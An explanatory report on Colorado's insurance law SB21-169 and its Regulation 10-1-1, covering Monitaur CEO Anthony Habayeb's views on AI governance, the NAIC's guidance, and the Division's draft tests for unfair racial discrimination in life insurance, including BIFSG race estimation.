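# Anthony Habayeb and Colorado's insurance AI law, SB21-169

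## Who Anthony Habayeb is and what SB21-169 prohibits

Anthony Habayeb is the co-founder and chief executive of Monitaur, a Massachusetts company that sells software for AI governance, meaning the policies, records, tests and approvals that a business uses to control the models it uses. Insurers are among its main customers. Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169 (SB21-169), enacted in 2021, prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly on grounds such as race, sex or disability, including through outside consumer data, algorithms and predictive models. The Colorado Division of Insurance (the Division) writes and enforces the rules under the statute. The rules require insurers to keep inventories of their models and records of their tests, which Monitaur's products are designed to produce.

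Habayeb came to insurance from other industries. He worked as a strategic consultant at Accenture and held executive posts at Gannett, Monster and Yahoo, according to *Anthony Habayeb*, a biography from NOLHGA, the national organization of the state funds that protect policyholders when a life or health insurer fails. He also advised the AI companies Authess, Talla and Frase before starting his own, Monitaur, according to its *ML Assurance Newsletter Issue 25*. In an article for the trade magazine *Carrier Management*, Habayeb (2023) wrote that he founded Monitaur in 2019, that he was inspired by the prospect of AI changing the fight against cancer, and that the company came to the insurance industry later. He argued that insurance should lead every other industry in demonstrating responsible AI governance, partly because an insurer that controls its own models can better judge and insure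 other companies' AI.

Habayeb has ties to both regulators and insurers. He is a director of the IRES Foundation, an educational body linked to the Insurance Regulatory Examiners Society, and NOLHGA describes him as a frequent contributor on AI risk to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate. *Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Anthony Habayeb Available*, a press release from his company, Monitaur, offering him to journalists as a commentator, names the insurers Unum and Progressive as customers. He has a financial interest in his subject because Monitaur sells software for the compliance work he recommends. He told Carrier Management in 2023 that insurance regulation is "decentralized and complex" and that the space between new technology and consumer protection was "a perfect place for Monitaur to focus".

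### State regulation and lawful discrimination

The decentralization Habayeb described stems from the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law that leaves insurance regulation largely to the states, each with its own laws and regulator. The NAIC drafts model laws to make the states' approaches more uniform, but a model law has no force in a state until that state adopts it. The same is true of the NAIC's AI guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2023), known as the Model Bulletin. Colorado's insurance commissioner, Michael Conway, firmly defends this arrangement. He told S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) that when other state or federal bodies try to regulate insurance, "they don't do a good job". In March 2026, the NAIC also opposed proposals in Congress to restrict or delay state oversight of AI, Monitaur's *AI Governance Newsletter* (2026) reported.

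State laws let insurers treat customers differently and prohibit only *unfair* discrimination, because insurers need to distinguish between risks. A company that charged cautious and reckless drivers the same premium would soon lose the cautious ones to competitors. The traditional test of whether a rate is fair is actuarial. Under a set of actuarial principles quoted by the law firm Saul Ewing (2025), a rate is fair if it is an actuarially sound estimate of what the insurer can expect an individual risk to cost. Drivers with speeding tickets, for example, pay more because they cost insurers more on average.

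That test gives no obvious answer when a factor predicts cost and also tracks race. Commenters disagreed about this in the letters that the NAIC (2023) collected on a draft of the Model Bulletin. A group of consumer representatives complained that the draft retreated from the NAIC's own 2020 principles, which had told insurers to avoid "proxy discrimination against protected classes", meaning harm done through a stand-in for race or another such trait. They argued that the older, purely actuarial reading of "unfair discrimination" was too narrow because unintended harm is as serious as intended harm. The InsurTech Coalition, which represents young technology-based insurers, argued instead that insurers treat consumers differently by design, and that regulators should protect risk-based pricing while they look for unfairness. By then, Colorado's legislature had settled on its own definition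 of unfair discrimination.

### The text of the statute

The Senate approved the bill 21 to 14 in May 2021, and the House approved it 41 to 23 in June. The governor signed it on 6 July, and it took effect on 7 September (Colorado General Assembly, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data*, 2021). In the opening findings of *Senate Bill 21-169*, legislators accepted that external data and predictive models can simplify and speed up insurance. They also found that the accuracy of such data varies greatly, that some models "may lack a sufficient rationale for use in insurance practices", and that their use may make insurance harder for protected groups to get and afford.

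SB21-169 prohibits insurers from unfairly discriminating, in any insurance practice, on the basis of race, color, religion, disability, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity or expression, or national or ethnic origin. It also prohibits them from using external consumer data, or algorithms and models that draw on such data, in a way that unfairly discriminates on those grounds. Age and income are not on the list. The ban on discriminatory uses of data applies "pursuant to rules adopted by the commissioner", so in practice it depends on how far the rulemaking has progressed.

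"Insurance practice" covers marketing, underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms), pricing, claims management, the methods insurers use to set reimbursements, and utilization management, which is a health insurer's review of whether care is necessary. The statute therefore covers models that select who receives advertisements for life insurance and models that flag claims for investigation.

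The statute applies to nearly all types of personal insurance. It excludes title insurance, surety bonds and most commercial insurance, but covers insurers issuing business owners' and commercial general liability policies with annual premiums of $10,000 or less. (The legislature's web summary words the commercial exclusion differently, but the enacted text is what binds insurers.) Life, annuity, long-term care and disability insurers may keep using medical, family-history, occupational and behavioral information about an individual without testing it, where it bears directly on sickness or death. Traditional underwriting practices and long-established ways of settling claims have similar protection. However, when an insurer tests a model that also uses external data, it must include these otherwise exempt factors in the test. For example, if a model uses both blood-pressure readings and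 credit scores, the insurer must include both when testing it.

The statute defines external consumer data and information sources (ECDIS) as data that an insurer uses to supplement traditional underwriting or other practices, or to establish "lifestyle indicators". It lists credit scores, court records and civil judgments, social media and purchasing habits, location, home ownership, education, occupation and licenses held. It also lets the commissioner refine the definition for particular types of insurance, which the commissioner did for life insurers in 2023. That rule, reproduced with the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), also covers data that *supplant* traditional factors. It adds biometric data, readings from internet-connected devices and risk scores derived from any of the listed sources, but excludes occupations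 directly related to mortality, morbidity or longevity risk. Including derived scores is important because insurers often buy a finished score from a vendor and never see the purchasing records or court filings behind it.

The statute defines an "algorithm" as any computational or machine learning process that "informs human decision making" in insurance, so it covers models even when an underwriter makes the final decision.

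SB21-169 requires the commissioner to make rules. Before adopting rules for any type of insurance, the commissioner must consult insurers, insurance producers (agents and brokers), consumer representatives and other interested parties in public meetings organized by type of insurance. The rules must set out how an insurer can show, "to the extent practicable", that it has tested for unfair discrimination. The commissioner must also consider any impact on insurers' solvency, and no rule could take effect before January 2023.

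The law also specifies some of what the rules must contain. They must require each insurer to disclose its external data sources, explain how it uses them, maintain a risk management framework designed to detect unfair discrimination, report the results and any corrective action, and have at least one officer attest that the framework operates continuously. Insurers get a reasonable time to fix a discriminatory model and may use data and models that the Division has already assessed and cleared. The information they submit is confidential. Private plaintiffs cannot subpoena it or use it in evidence, but the commissioner can use it in official proceedings. Because the public will rarely see this evidence, the Division is the main check on insurers' models.

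The main result of that process so far is a governance rule, Regulation 10-1-1, which now applies to individual life insurance, private passenger auto insurance and health benefit plans (Colorado Division of Insurance, *Amended Regulation 10-1-1*, 2025).

### What counts as unfair discrimination

The definition of unfair discrimination has three elements, and an insurer's use of external data or a model meets the definition only if all are present:

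1. The data or model has a correlation to a protected characteristic.
2. Its use results in a disproportionately negative outcome for the group concerned.
3. The harm to the group "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", a comparison that takes in the insurer's losses and its underwriting costs.

Intent is not among them. The insurer need not know that a score tracks race, let alone have chosen it for that reason.

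A hypothetical life insurer buys a credit-based score and charges applicants below a cut-off 40 percent more. If 30 percent of Black applicants fall below the cut-off, against 15 percent of white applicants, the score correlates with race, and using it raises premiums for Black applicants as a group. Whether this is unfair depends on low scorers' expected claims. If those are about 40 percent higher than the claims of other applicants of the same age and health, the surcharge matches the losses and the insurer has a good case for keeping it, even though it falls more heavily on Black applicants. If they are only 10 percent higher, and underwriting costs do not explain the rest, most of the surcharge has no basis in the risk, and using the score would be unfair discrimination under the statute.

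The example shows that much of the actuarial tradition survives in Colorado's law, since an insurer can still defend a difference in price that reflects a difference in cost. In 2021, when the law was new, Steven Morelli, a reporter for an insurance news service, noted in *Colorado Law Bars Insurance Discrimination By Data* that the law does not directly bar insurers from using credit histories to set individual rates. Under the older approach, an insurer that could justify a rate by expected cost had little reason to ask who was paying it. The larger change is that insurers now have to look at outcomes by group and be ready to show the regulator what they found.

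The statute leaves some hard questions to rulemaking. It gives no figure for how far an outcome may exceed a "reasonable correlation" before it becomes unlawful. It also does not make clear whether insurers should measure the link between score and cost across all applicants or within each racial group. The results can differ, since a score may predict deaths well overall but poorly among Black applicants. Either measurement is difficult because the statute does not require insurers to collect applicants' race. Officials were still working out what is unfair and how to detect it without race data when Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Tries to Stop Insurance Discrimination in Age of AI* (2024) appeared. The Division's draft testing regulation of September 2023 had proposed numerical answers for life underwriting.

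### Habayeb's record on Colorado

Habayeb often speaks and writes about AI in insurance. Besides the *Carrier Management* pieces, he gave the magazine a 37-minute video interview, *Creating Trust, Visibility in Insurance with AI*, and appeared on The Insurtech Leadership Podcast. Monitaur's website library includes a webinar he did with a Vermont state insurance regulator. Two Monitaur interviews also quote or paraphrase him at some length. In *Governance as a roadmap for AI transformation in insurance*, recorded at a 2025 industry conference in Las Vegas, he discussed what regulators will want to see in financial examinations. In *CIO chat*, he discussed insurers' responsibility for models they buy. Neither interview mentions Colorado.

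No direct remark by Habayeb on SB21-169 has turned up in these venues. He may have made one elsewhere, for example in comments to the Division or at an NAIC meeting, but there is no published statement of his opinion of the law to quote.

His company, Monitaur, has written about a different Colorado statute. *Colorado's SB26-189* (2026), an unsigned post that also promotes the company's products, explains the law that replaced the state's general AI act. It mentions an exemption for certain insurers that already comply with state insurance law, but does not discuss SB21-169. It was the only post on Colorado in Monitaur's blog index in late 2026.

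This report therefore attributes to Habayeb only words he signed or spoke, and attributes unsigned company text to Monitaur. When it applies his general position to a Colorado rule he has not discussed, it calls the connection an inference.

Habayeb and Andrew Clark, Monitaur's chief technology officer, signed a letter of 5 September 2023 commenting on the draft Model Bulletin. This is the closest Habayeb has come to the subject of the statute. The letter is in the same NAIC collection as the consumer representatives' complaint. They addressed it to a committee on which Conway, Colorado's commissioner, was a co-vice chair, and told its members that Monitaur had been presenting to the NAIC, state insurance departments and trade associations since 2020. They did not name Colorado, and they said they were offering no opinion on whether the bulletin was legal.

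Habayeb and Clark did, however, defend the draft's definition of "bias", calling it "technically valuable". The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, wanted the NAIC to delete it and refer only to unfair discrimination, which existing model law already defined. In one guideline, Habayeb and Clark even proposed replacing "unfair discrimination" with a list of things to detect that ended in "Biases". They reasoned that insurers can measure statistical differences between groups whatever regulators decide about fairness, which was "not settled as an insurance regulatory matter".

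That was an accurate description of the country in 2023. Colorado, though, had had a statutory definition in force for two years. Under that definition, a measured difference between groups is not enough to show unfairness; someone must also judge whether the difference exceeds what losses and costs can explain. It is reasonable to infer that Habayeb would support the measurement Colorado wants, but he has not said how he would distinguish a justified difference from an unfair one.

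## Governance and documentation under Regulation 10-1-1

Regulation 10-1-1 sets out how life, auto and health insurers in Colorado must govern the external data (ECDIS) and models that SB21-169 covers. It does not apply to models that use no external data. Each insurer must have policies, controls and records designed to determine whether its data and models may discriminate unfairly by race. If tests prescribed by the Division detect unfair discrimination, the insurer must correct it. The Division has not yet prescribed any tests, so for now the regulation mostly covers management and record-keeping.

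### The records an insurer must keep

The Colorado Division of Insurance lists fourteen components that an insurer's framework must include, and eleven of them begin with the word "Documented". A hypothetical auto insurer can illustrate how they fit together. It buys a driving score from a vendor and uses it to set premiums. The vendor computes the score from telematics, which is data that a phone or a device in the car collects on braking, speed and time of day.

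The insurer must have written principles to guide its use of such data, and its board of directors, or a committee of the board, must oversee the whole framework. Senior managers are responsible for the strategy. They must decide who can make which decisions, and they must receive regular reports on the score's performance and risks. The regulation does not specify a record of the board's oversight, but minutes and the management reports would be the natural evidence. The insurer must also document a governance group drawn from across the business. Where the insurer has such staff, the group includes lawyers, compliance officers, risk managers, underwriters, actuaries, data scientists, and people who work in product development, marketing and customer service.

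Written policies must cover the score from design and testing to daily use, assign roles, and provide for staff training. They must also ensure that the underlying data are credible, relevant and appropriate for their purpose. Other documents explain how the insurer ranks the risks of its models, with reasonable consideration of their effects on consumers, and how it handles complaints. If the score raises a driver's premium, the insurer must give the driver enough information "to take meaningful action", such as pointing out that someone else was driving the car.

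The inventory must list every external data source, algorithm and model in use, along with its detailed description, purpose, outputs and version control. The entry for the driving score might record that version 3.1 turns six months of trips into a number from 1 to 100, which raises or lowers the premium. If the vendor replaces it with version 3.2, the insurer must explain any material change and the reason for it. With both records, an examiner should be able to tell which version priced a particular policy.

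The insurer must also document how it monitors the score's performance, including model drift, the loss of accuracy when conditions move away from those in the data used to build a model. For example, a score built on commuters' trips may predict claims less well once many of them work from home. The insurer must also describe how it selected the vendor and how it intends to use the product. An insurer that buys the score remains responsible for meeting every requirement and producing any documents the Division considers necessary. The vendor may send documents directly to the Division, which could help if it does not want the insurer to see how the score works. Each year, the insurer must review the entire framework and update the documents.

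Most of this material stays with the insurer unless the Division requests it. Each year the insurer files a summary of at most ten pages, with the title and qualifications of the person responsible for each requirement. An officer must sign it and attest that the company complies, or else the company must submit a corrective action plan. The summary must address components 1 to 13, but not component 14, the annual review. That omission may be left over from the 2023 version, which had only thirteen components.

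According to the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.001* (2025), insurers that use no external data are exempt from the framework, but an officer must "unambiguously state" in an attestation filed each year that the insurer uses none. Penalties for breaking the regulation include fines, orders to stop a practice, and suspension or loss of the insurer's license.

### From the 2023 draft to the 2025 amendment

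The Division published its first draft in February 2023, for life insurers only. Jason Lapham, who directed its big data and AI policy, worried that "[s]ome carriers have fairly little to no governance" over these data and tools (BCLP, *The Future of Insurance*, 2023). The draft covered all the groups that the statute protects, according to *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance* (Morelli, 2023). Insurers would have had six months to file a status report and a year to comply, and would then have reported every two years.

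The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association that later opposed the NAIC's definition of "bias", considered the draft unworkable. Its senior actuary, Brian Bayerle, told Morelli that the approach was "extremely prescriptive" and that the information the Division wanted "will not lend itself to useful analysis". He expected the draft to discourage insurers from innovating, whether alone or with outside partners, and found it hard to see how it would benefit consumers.

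The Division adopted the final regulation on September 21, 2023, and it took effect on November 14. It was narrower than the draft because it limited the framework to race, although the statute also protects groups defined by sex, disability, religion and other traits. Otherwise it closely followed the draft but added a duty for insurers to remedy any unfair discrimination they detect, according to Alston & Bird's *New Final AI Regulation from Colorado Department of Insurance* (2023). It also required life insurers to report every year instead of every two years.

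Bayerle's complaint about prescriptiveness is only partly convincing against the adopted text. The regulation specifies which documents insurers must keep but sets few requirements for their content. For example, it sets no minimum accuracy for a model and no level of drift at which an insurer must withdraw one. His doubt about useful analysis is harder to dismiss, because the regulator can collect many descriptions of models without learning how they affect different groups.

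On August 20, 2025, the Division extended the regulation to auto and health insurers, effective October 15 (InsureReinsure, *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation*, 2025). For auto insurers, the amended text names telematics as ECDIS, so it covers insurance priced by driving behavior, the Casualty Actuarial Society noted. For health insurers, it excludes an individual's medical records from the definition of ECDIS. *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025) identified two notable new duties. First, data must be credible, relevant and appropriate. Second, when a health insurer uses external data or a model to inform a decision to modify or deny a request for authorization before or during treatment, a health care provider acting for the insurer must be ultimately responsible for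 that decision.

The American Academy of Actuaries (2025) had commented on a draft of this amendment in June. Its subcommittee on life underwriting supported Colorado's aim but objected to several passages, and the adopted text differs from the draft on most of the points it raised:

- The draft defined an "adverse decision" by comparison with "the most favorable treatment". The subcommittee pointed out that a life insurance applicant who missed a fast-track offer, but got a better risk class after a slower review, might count as having suffered one. The adopted text has no such definition.
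- The draft referred to "statistical representativeness, data quality, data validity, and appropriateness". The subcommittee wanted to know whether the data should represent an insurer's existing customers or its target market, and whether insurers would have to check government sources such as court records for bias. That wording is also gone.
- The subcommittee asked the Division to include beneficiaries among the people whose interests insurers must consider, and the adopted text does.
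- It recommended deleting the clause on health care providers because the clause seemed to move responsibility from the insurer to the provider, contrary to the rule that insurers remain responsible for their vendors. The Division kept it.

Alvarez and colleagues read the provider clause more simply, as a requirement to keep a human in the loop for coverage decisions, which is probably its purpose. The actuaries' concern was still reasonable, because the text does not explain how a provider can be "ultimately responsible" for a denial while the insurer remains responsible for the framework that produced it.

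### Reporting dates and the postponed test results

The amended regulation gives auto and health insurers a later timetable than life insurers.

| Duty | Life insurers | Auto and health insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Progress report | June 1, 2024 | December 1, 2025 |
| First annual compliance report; all framework documents available on request | December 1, 2024 | July 1, 2026 |
| Later annual reports | Every December 1 | Every July 1 |

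The eleventh component of the framework is a description of the insurer's quantitative tests for unfair discrimination, including methods, assumptions, results and any corrective steps. Life insurers asked how they could describe tests that the Colorado Division of Insurance had not yet specified. In October 2024 the Division waived this part of the report. A year later, in *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Division limited the waiver to the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025 and told life insurers to include the description after that.

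The Division changed its position again on June 10, 2026, three weeks before the first auto and health reports were due. The waiver now covers all three types of insurance and lasts for each type until the Division adopts testing rules, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The auto and health reports of July 2026 therefore did not have to describe any tests. Neither did the life insurers' report of December 1, 2026, which would have been the first to do so under the previous bulletin. All other requirements remain in force, but insurers' filings under them are confidential.

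### The Model Bulletin and the NAIC's evaluation tool

Insurers that operate in several states also have to consider the NAIC's Model Bulletin, which covers much of the same ground as Colorado's 2023 rule. A comparison on JD Supra shows the main differences. The bulletin applies to every type of insurer and to any AI system that makes or supports decisions affecting consumers, whether or not it uses external data. It covers arbitrary decisions and other unfair trade practices as well as unfair discrimination. However, it only encourages insurers to adopt a written AI program and expects them to have an inventory ready if a regulator asks for one, whereas Colorado requires the framework and annual reports. The bulletin also recommends contracts that let the insurer audit its vendors and require vendors to cooperate with regulators, while Colorado leaves the terms to the insurer.

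The NAIC developed the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questionnaires later renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, to help examiners check how insurers govern AI in practice. It is not a certification, a rating system or a new law, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. Twelve states, including Colorado, began a pilot in March 2026 that was to run through September. Some states used the questionnaires in scheduled examinations and others sent them out separately, according to minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). The working group aimed to adopt a final version at its fall meeting.

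The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, the version of the questionnaires that followed feedback from the pilot, has four exhibits. In Exhibit A, an insurer counts its AI systems and models by business function. Exhibit B covers its AI program, Exhibit C its high-risk models and Exhibit D the data behind them. Regulators can choose whether to use the exhibits, and an insurer that already has an inventory may offer it in place of Exhibit A. A Colorado insurer could therefore reuse part of its work under Regulation 10-1-1, but only for models that use external data.

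### Habayeb's case for governance

Habayeb argues for governance and documentation in the June 2023 *Carrier Management* article and in Monitaur's *NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), a first-person guide for insurers. The guide lists Colorado among the pilot states but does not discuss Regulation 10-1-1, so all links below between his argument and the regulation's clauses are inferences.

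Habayeb's first premise is that controls make AI insurable and so speed its adoption. In the article, he traced insurance back to ship merchants who pooled money to protect one another's fleets, and argued that highways, office buildings, medical devices and flights all depend on it. People take on risky projects when insurers will cover the losses, which insurers do when the risk has been controlled. If the same holds for AI, companies with well-governed models will find insurance more easily and adopt AI faster. Bayerle predicted nearly the opposite, that Colorado's draft would hold innovation back. Each may be right about different controls. A version history that lets an insurer trace a pricing error in an hour probably makes the insurer more willing to use models, but a report that nobody reads only adds expense.

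No clause of Regulation 10-1-1 deals with insurability. The closest are the requirements to rank the risks of models and monitor their performance, but these relate to it only loosely. An underwriter deciding whether to insure a company's AI wants to know how much money the company could lose. Colorado's rule protects consumers from unfair treatment, which may cost the company nothing.

Habayeb's second premise, that insurers should lead other industries in governing AI, fits the clauses on boards and senior managers better. In the Monitaur guide, he asked insurers whether they had a written AI program and whether their board was involved, and described most of what the tool covers as "just fundamentally good business". Colorado law requires board oversight and written principles. Habayeb's argument gives an insurer a reason to do both willingly, but it does not help the Division decide what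 to do about an insurer that keeps the documents and ignores them.

His third premise concerns the inventory. "You can't govern what you can't see," he wrote, adding that an inventory "needs to go beyond GenerativeAI use cases". The advice makes sense because many pricing models are much older than chatbots. Insurers commonly use generalized linear models, a statistical method that can estimate, for example, how a driver's age relates to the chance of an accident. The NAIC has since moved in the same direction. Its revised supplement has separate columns for these models and explicitly requests a model inventory, according to its *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* summary of changes.

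Colorado's inventory clause already covers older methods because it applies to models that use external data, whatever their type. A simple pricing formula that includes a credit score belongs on the list, but a generative AI system that summarizes claims files without external data does not. An insurer that followed Habayeb's advice would list more systems than Colorado requires. It would also consider whether a model could threaten its own finances, a risk he said regulators care about as much as effects on consumers. Where Regulation 10-1-1 requires insurers to rank risks, it mentions only effects on consumers.

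Habayeb accepted that insurers are ultimately responsible for their own compliance when they use AI from outside vendors, but he saw "a lot of fog" around whether and how regulators would evaluate those vendors directly. Regulation 10-1-1 clears up some of this for Colorado. It makes the insurer responsible, requires it to document how it selects and oversees vendors, and lets the Division obtain a vendor's documents through the insurer. It is still unclear what an insurer should do when a vendor refuses to disclose how a score works. The insurer could stop buying the score, but threatening to do so gives it little leverage if competing vendors are equally secretive. PYMNTS reported that an NAIC working group has considered a framework that would require vendors to supply documentation on their models' assumptions, limitations and performance. Insurers would still be responsible for validating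 and monitoring what they buy.

Habayeb expected Exhibit D to be challenging because it covers the origin and quality of so many data elements, and he warned of "a lot of effort that could happen without clear value or results". A letter in the NAIC's *Combined Comments* on an earlier version suggested that the NAIC's privacy working group might be a better place for those questions. His concern resembles the actuaries' objection to the data-quality wording in Colorado's 2025 draft, and even Bayerle's complaint about information that nobody can analyze. Unlike Bayerle, Habayeb objects to one exhibit but supports the overall project. The project also suits his company, which sells software for keeping the records.

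### Complete records and fair outcomes

Edin Imsirovic of the credit rating agency AM Best told the NAIC's working group in August 2026 that two companies can have the same policy but very different governance in practice. According to the NAIC minutes, he said a monitoring dashboard is weak evidence of governance if it never leads anyone to change anything. He suggested that companies should be able to give an example of a person challenging or stopping a model's result.

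Monitaur took up the point later that month in an unsigned post, *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month*. The post contrasted a real governance program with a "paper program" and argued that dated approvals and test results made at the time are more persuasive than documents assembled for an examination. This is a sensible standard, and Regulation 10-1-1 partly supports it through version control, change records and annual reviews. The standard helps an examiner judge whether the insurer's controls operated, which is a separate question from whether the model treated people fairly.

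For example, suppose the insurer's board reviews the hypothetical driving score every quarter, the inventory is up to date, the vendor has answered every question, and the score predicts claims as well as it did a year ago. Suppose also that the score penalizes driving at night, that Black drivers in the state work more night shifts than white drivers, and that the penalty is twice as large as the extra claims justify. The insurer's records might not show this, because its monitoring compares the score with claims across all drivers and the annual report does not have to describe a test by race. An officer could honestly attest that the company complies with the governance rule even though the score discriminates unfairly under the statute.

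The insurer could look for the problem voluntarily, and the regulation's general aim gives it a reason to. Habayeb's case for governance would also support this, since an insurer has to know which models it uses before it can test them. But he has not said, in these texts or in the 2023 letter to the NAIC, how an insurer should judge a racial difference once it finds one. To find one, the insurer would have to compare outcomes by race, usually without knowing its customers' race.

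## Testing insurance models for unfair discrimination

Because Colorado does not require insurers to ask applicants their race, the Division proposed in 2023 that life insurers estimate it from names and addresses. The Division began with race because a method for inferring it already existed, according to *Protecting consumers* (2024), an article from the actuarial consulting firm Milliman.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

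The method is Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). It starts with the racial makeup of people who share the applicant's surname. It then adjusts for how common the first name is in each group and for the share of each group that lives in the applicant's area. For race *r*, surname *s*, first name *f* and location *g*, the formula is:

P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all groups)

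As an invented example with only two groups, suppose that 60 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40 percent are white. The applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, but a white person is four times as likely as a Black person to live in the applicant's ZIP code. Multiplying these figures gives 0.6 × 2 × 1 = 1.2 for Black and 0.4 × 1 × 4 = 1.6 for white. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 1.2 ÷ 2.8, or 43 percent.

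An insurer that assigns each person to their most likely group would count this applicant as white, while one that uses the probabilities would count the applicant partly in each group. Milliman pointed out that the Division's draft did not make clear which method to use. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) warned in comments on the draft that this choice, and the choice between 2010 and 2020 census data, could change a test's result.

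The formula assumes that names and addresses are unrelated within each racial group, which is not quite true because relatives who share a surname often live near each other. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared BIFSG's estimates with the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. Of the 433,825 who described themselves as Black, the method labeled 65 percent Black and 32 percent white. About 22 percent of the people it labeled Black were white.

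Such errors mix the groups, which tends to shrink any difference between them. Xin and colleagues matched each voter with the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group, sex and ZIP code. Based on self-reported race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. Mixing alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71, but the gap measured with BIFSG was $3.42. BIFSG tends to assign people to the main racial group in their neighborhood, and premiums also vary by neighborhood, so its errors are related to premiums.

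BIFSG can therefore hide a gap or exaggerate it, and an insurer without race data cannot easily tell which. The exaggeration may be smaller in life insurance, where ZIP codes probably affect prices less than in the North Carolina data, in which premiums could differ only by age, sex and ZIP code.

### The 2023 draft applied to one insurer

The Colorado Division of Insurance released its draft testing regulation on September 27, 2023, six days after it adopted the governance rule, and accepted comments until October 26, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). Under the draft, insurers would have filed their first test reports on April 1, 2024, and new ones every year. The draft, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, covers two outcomes of life underwriting: whether the insurer approves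 an application and how much it charges.

A hypothetical life insurer uses a credit-based score and home-ownership records alongside medical information. All its numbers here are invented. It first runs BIFSG on everyone who has applied since it began using external data and sorts them into the draft's four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and white. It finds 8,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants. (The other two groups would go through the same steps.)

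The insurer then compares approvals using logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. It may control for policy type, face amount (the sum the policy pays at death), age, gender and tobacco use, to compare applicants who are alike in these respects. The insurer has approved 90 percent of white applicants and 83 percent of Black applicants, and the seven-point gap remains after the controls.

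Next, the insurer checks whether the gap is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.05. This means that a gap at least this large would appear less than one time in twenty if the groups' true approval rates were equal. With 10,000 applicants, a seven-point gap is easily significant. Because the gap is also at least five percentage points, the insurer must test individual variables. A significant gap of four points would have ended the approval test.

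The test could easily have ended here for other reasons. A smaller insurer with the same approval rates among 200 white and 100 Black applicants would get a p-value of about 0.09 and could stop. Errors in BIFSG could also end the test by narrowing the measured gap. Suppose the true approval rates are 90 percent for white applicants and 83 percent for Black applicants, a quarter of the people labeled Black are white, and a tenth of those labeled white are Black, which is close to the error rates in North Carolina. If the errors are otherwise unrelated to approval, the measured rates would be 89.3 and 84.8 percent, a gap of less than five points.

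The result also depends on which factors the test controls for. The American Academy of Actuaries asked how the Division had chosen them, since health history seemed appropriate to include. If differences in health explained three of the seven points, a test that controlled for health would have found a gap of four points. This stage is a broad screen because the Division's list is narrower, and only the follow-up test considers medical factors.

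The premium test uses linear regression, which models a quantity rather than a yes-or-no outcome, on the premium per $1,000 of face amount. The controls and the p-value are the same, but the wording of the 5 percent threshold is unclear. Suppose white policyholders pay $2.00, Black policyholders pay $2.11 and the average for all policies is $2.02. The threshold in the draft is a rate at least 5 percent above the average for all policies. Black policyholders pay about 4.5 percent more than that average, so on a literal reading the test ends. But the 11-cent gap between the groups is about 5.4 percent of the average, which would trigger more testing if the threshold applies to the gap. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) read the threshold as applying to the gap.

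To find out which variables contribute to the approval gap, the insurer fits two more logistic regressions. The first includes all the insurer's variables, both external and traditional, and the second adds estimated race. The insurer then compares each external variable's coefficient, which measures how strongly the variable is associated with approval, across the two models. If the coefficient for a low credit score is −0.80 in the first model and −0.65 in the second, some of the score's apparent effect has shifted to race, which suggests that the score was partly a proxy for race.

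Under the draft, "any" difference in an external variable's coefficient makes that variable, and the model that uses it, unfairly discriminatory. The insurer would have to correct its use of home ownership even if the coefficient moved only from 0.300 to 0.299. The American Academy of Actuaries objected that adding a variable to a regression often changes the other coefficients, because the regression estimates them all together. Almost any model that reached this stage would therefore fail. Huang and Hooker used a minimum shift of 10 percent in their version of the test, a figure they chose by judgment. With that minimum, the insurer would have to correct its use of the credit score, whose coefficient moved by 19 percent, but not its use of home ownership.

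The insurer must "immediately take reasonable steps" to remedy the outcome and do any further testing needed to show that those steps worked. The draft does not list acceptable remedies, but the insurer might drop the credit score, give it less weight or replace it. If dropping the score changes approval rates to 91 percent for white applicants and 87 percent for Black applicants, the gap is below the threshold. The insurer's report to the Division must include the coefficients, the corrective steps and their timing, and the name and version of each model tested.

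### Problems with the draft's tests

Setting a minimum shift would not solve the main problem with the variable test, which is that it examines only the insurer's own decisions. Suppose an insurer charges $1.50 per $1,000, plus 50 cents for applicants with low credit scores. A regression that includes the score will estimate the surcharge at 50 cents whether or not it also includes race, because race is not in the formula. The coefficient will not change, however closely the score tracks race and however badly it predicts deaths. Real pricing formulas are more complicated than the regressions used to approximate them, so coefficients usually would change, but the size of the change would depend partly on how good the approximation was.

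The test also omits the statute's comparison of the harm with the insurer's losses and underwriting costs. The draft's tests do not include data on deaths or costs, so an insurer could not use them to show that a surcharge matched the risk.

Huang and Hooker criticized the draft for not naming the kind of fairness it tests. They matched its approval and premium tests to conditional demographic parity, which requires equal average outcomes across groups after controlling for legitimate risk factors. They matched the variable test to proxy discrimination, in which a variable stands in for race. A model can satisfy one standard and fail the other. Huang recommended that regulators provide a definition of fairness for the regressions or explain the reasoning behind them, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*.

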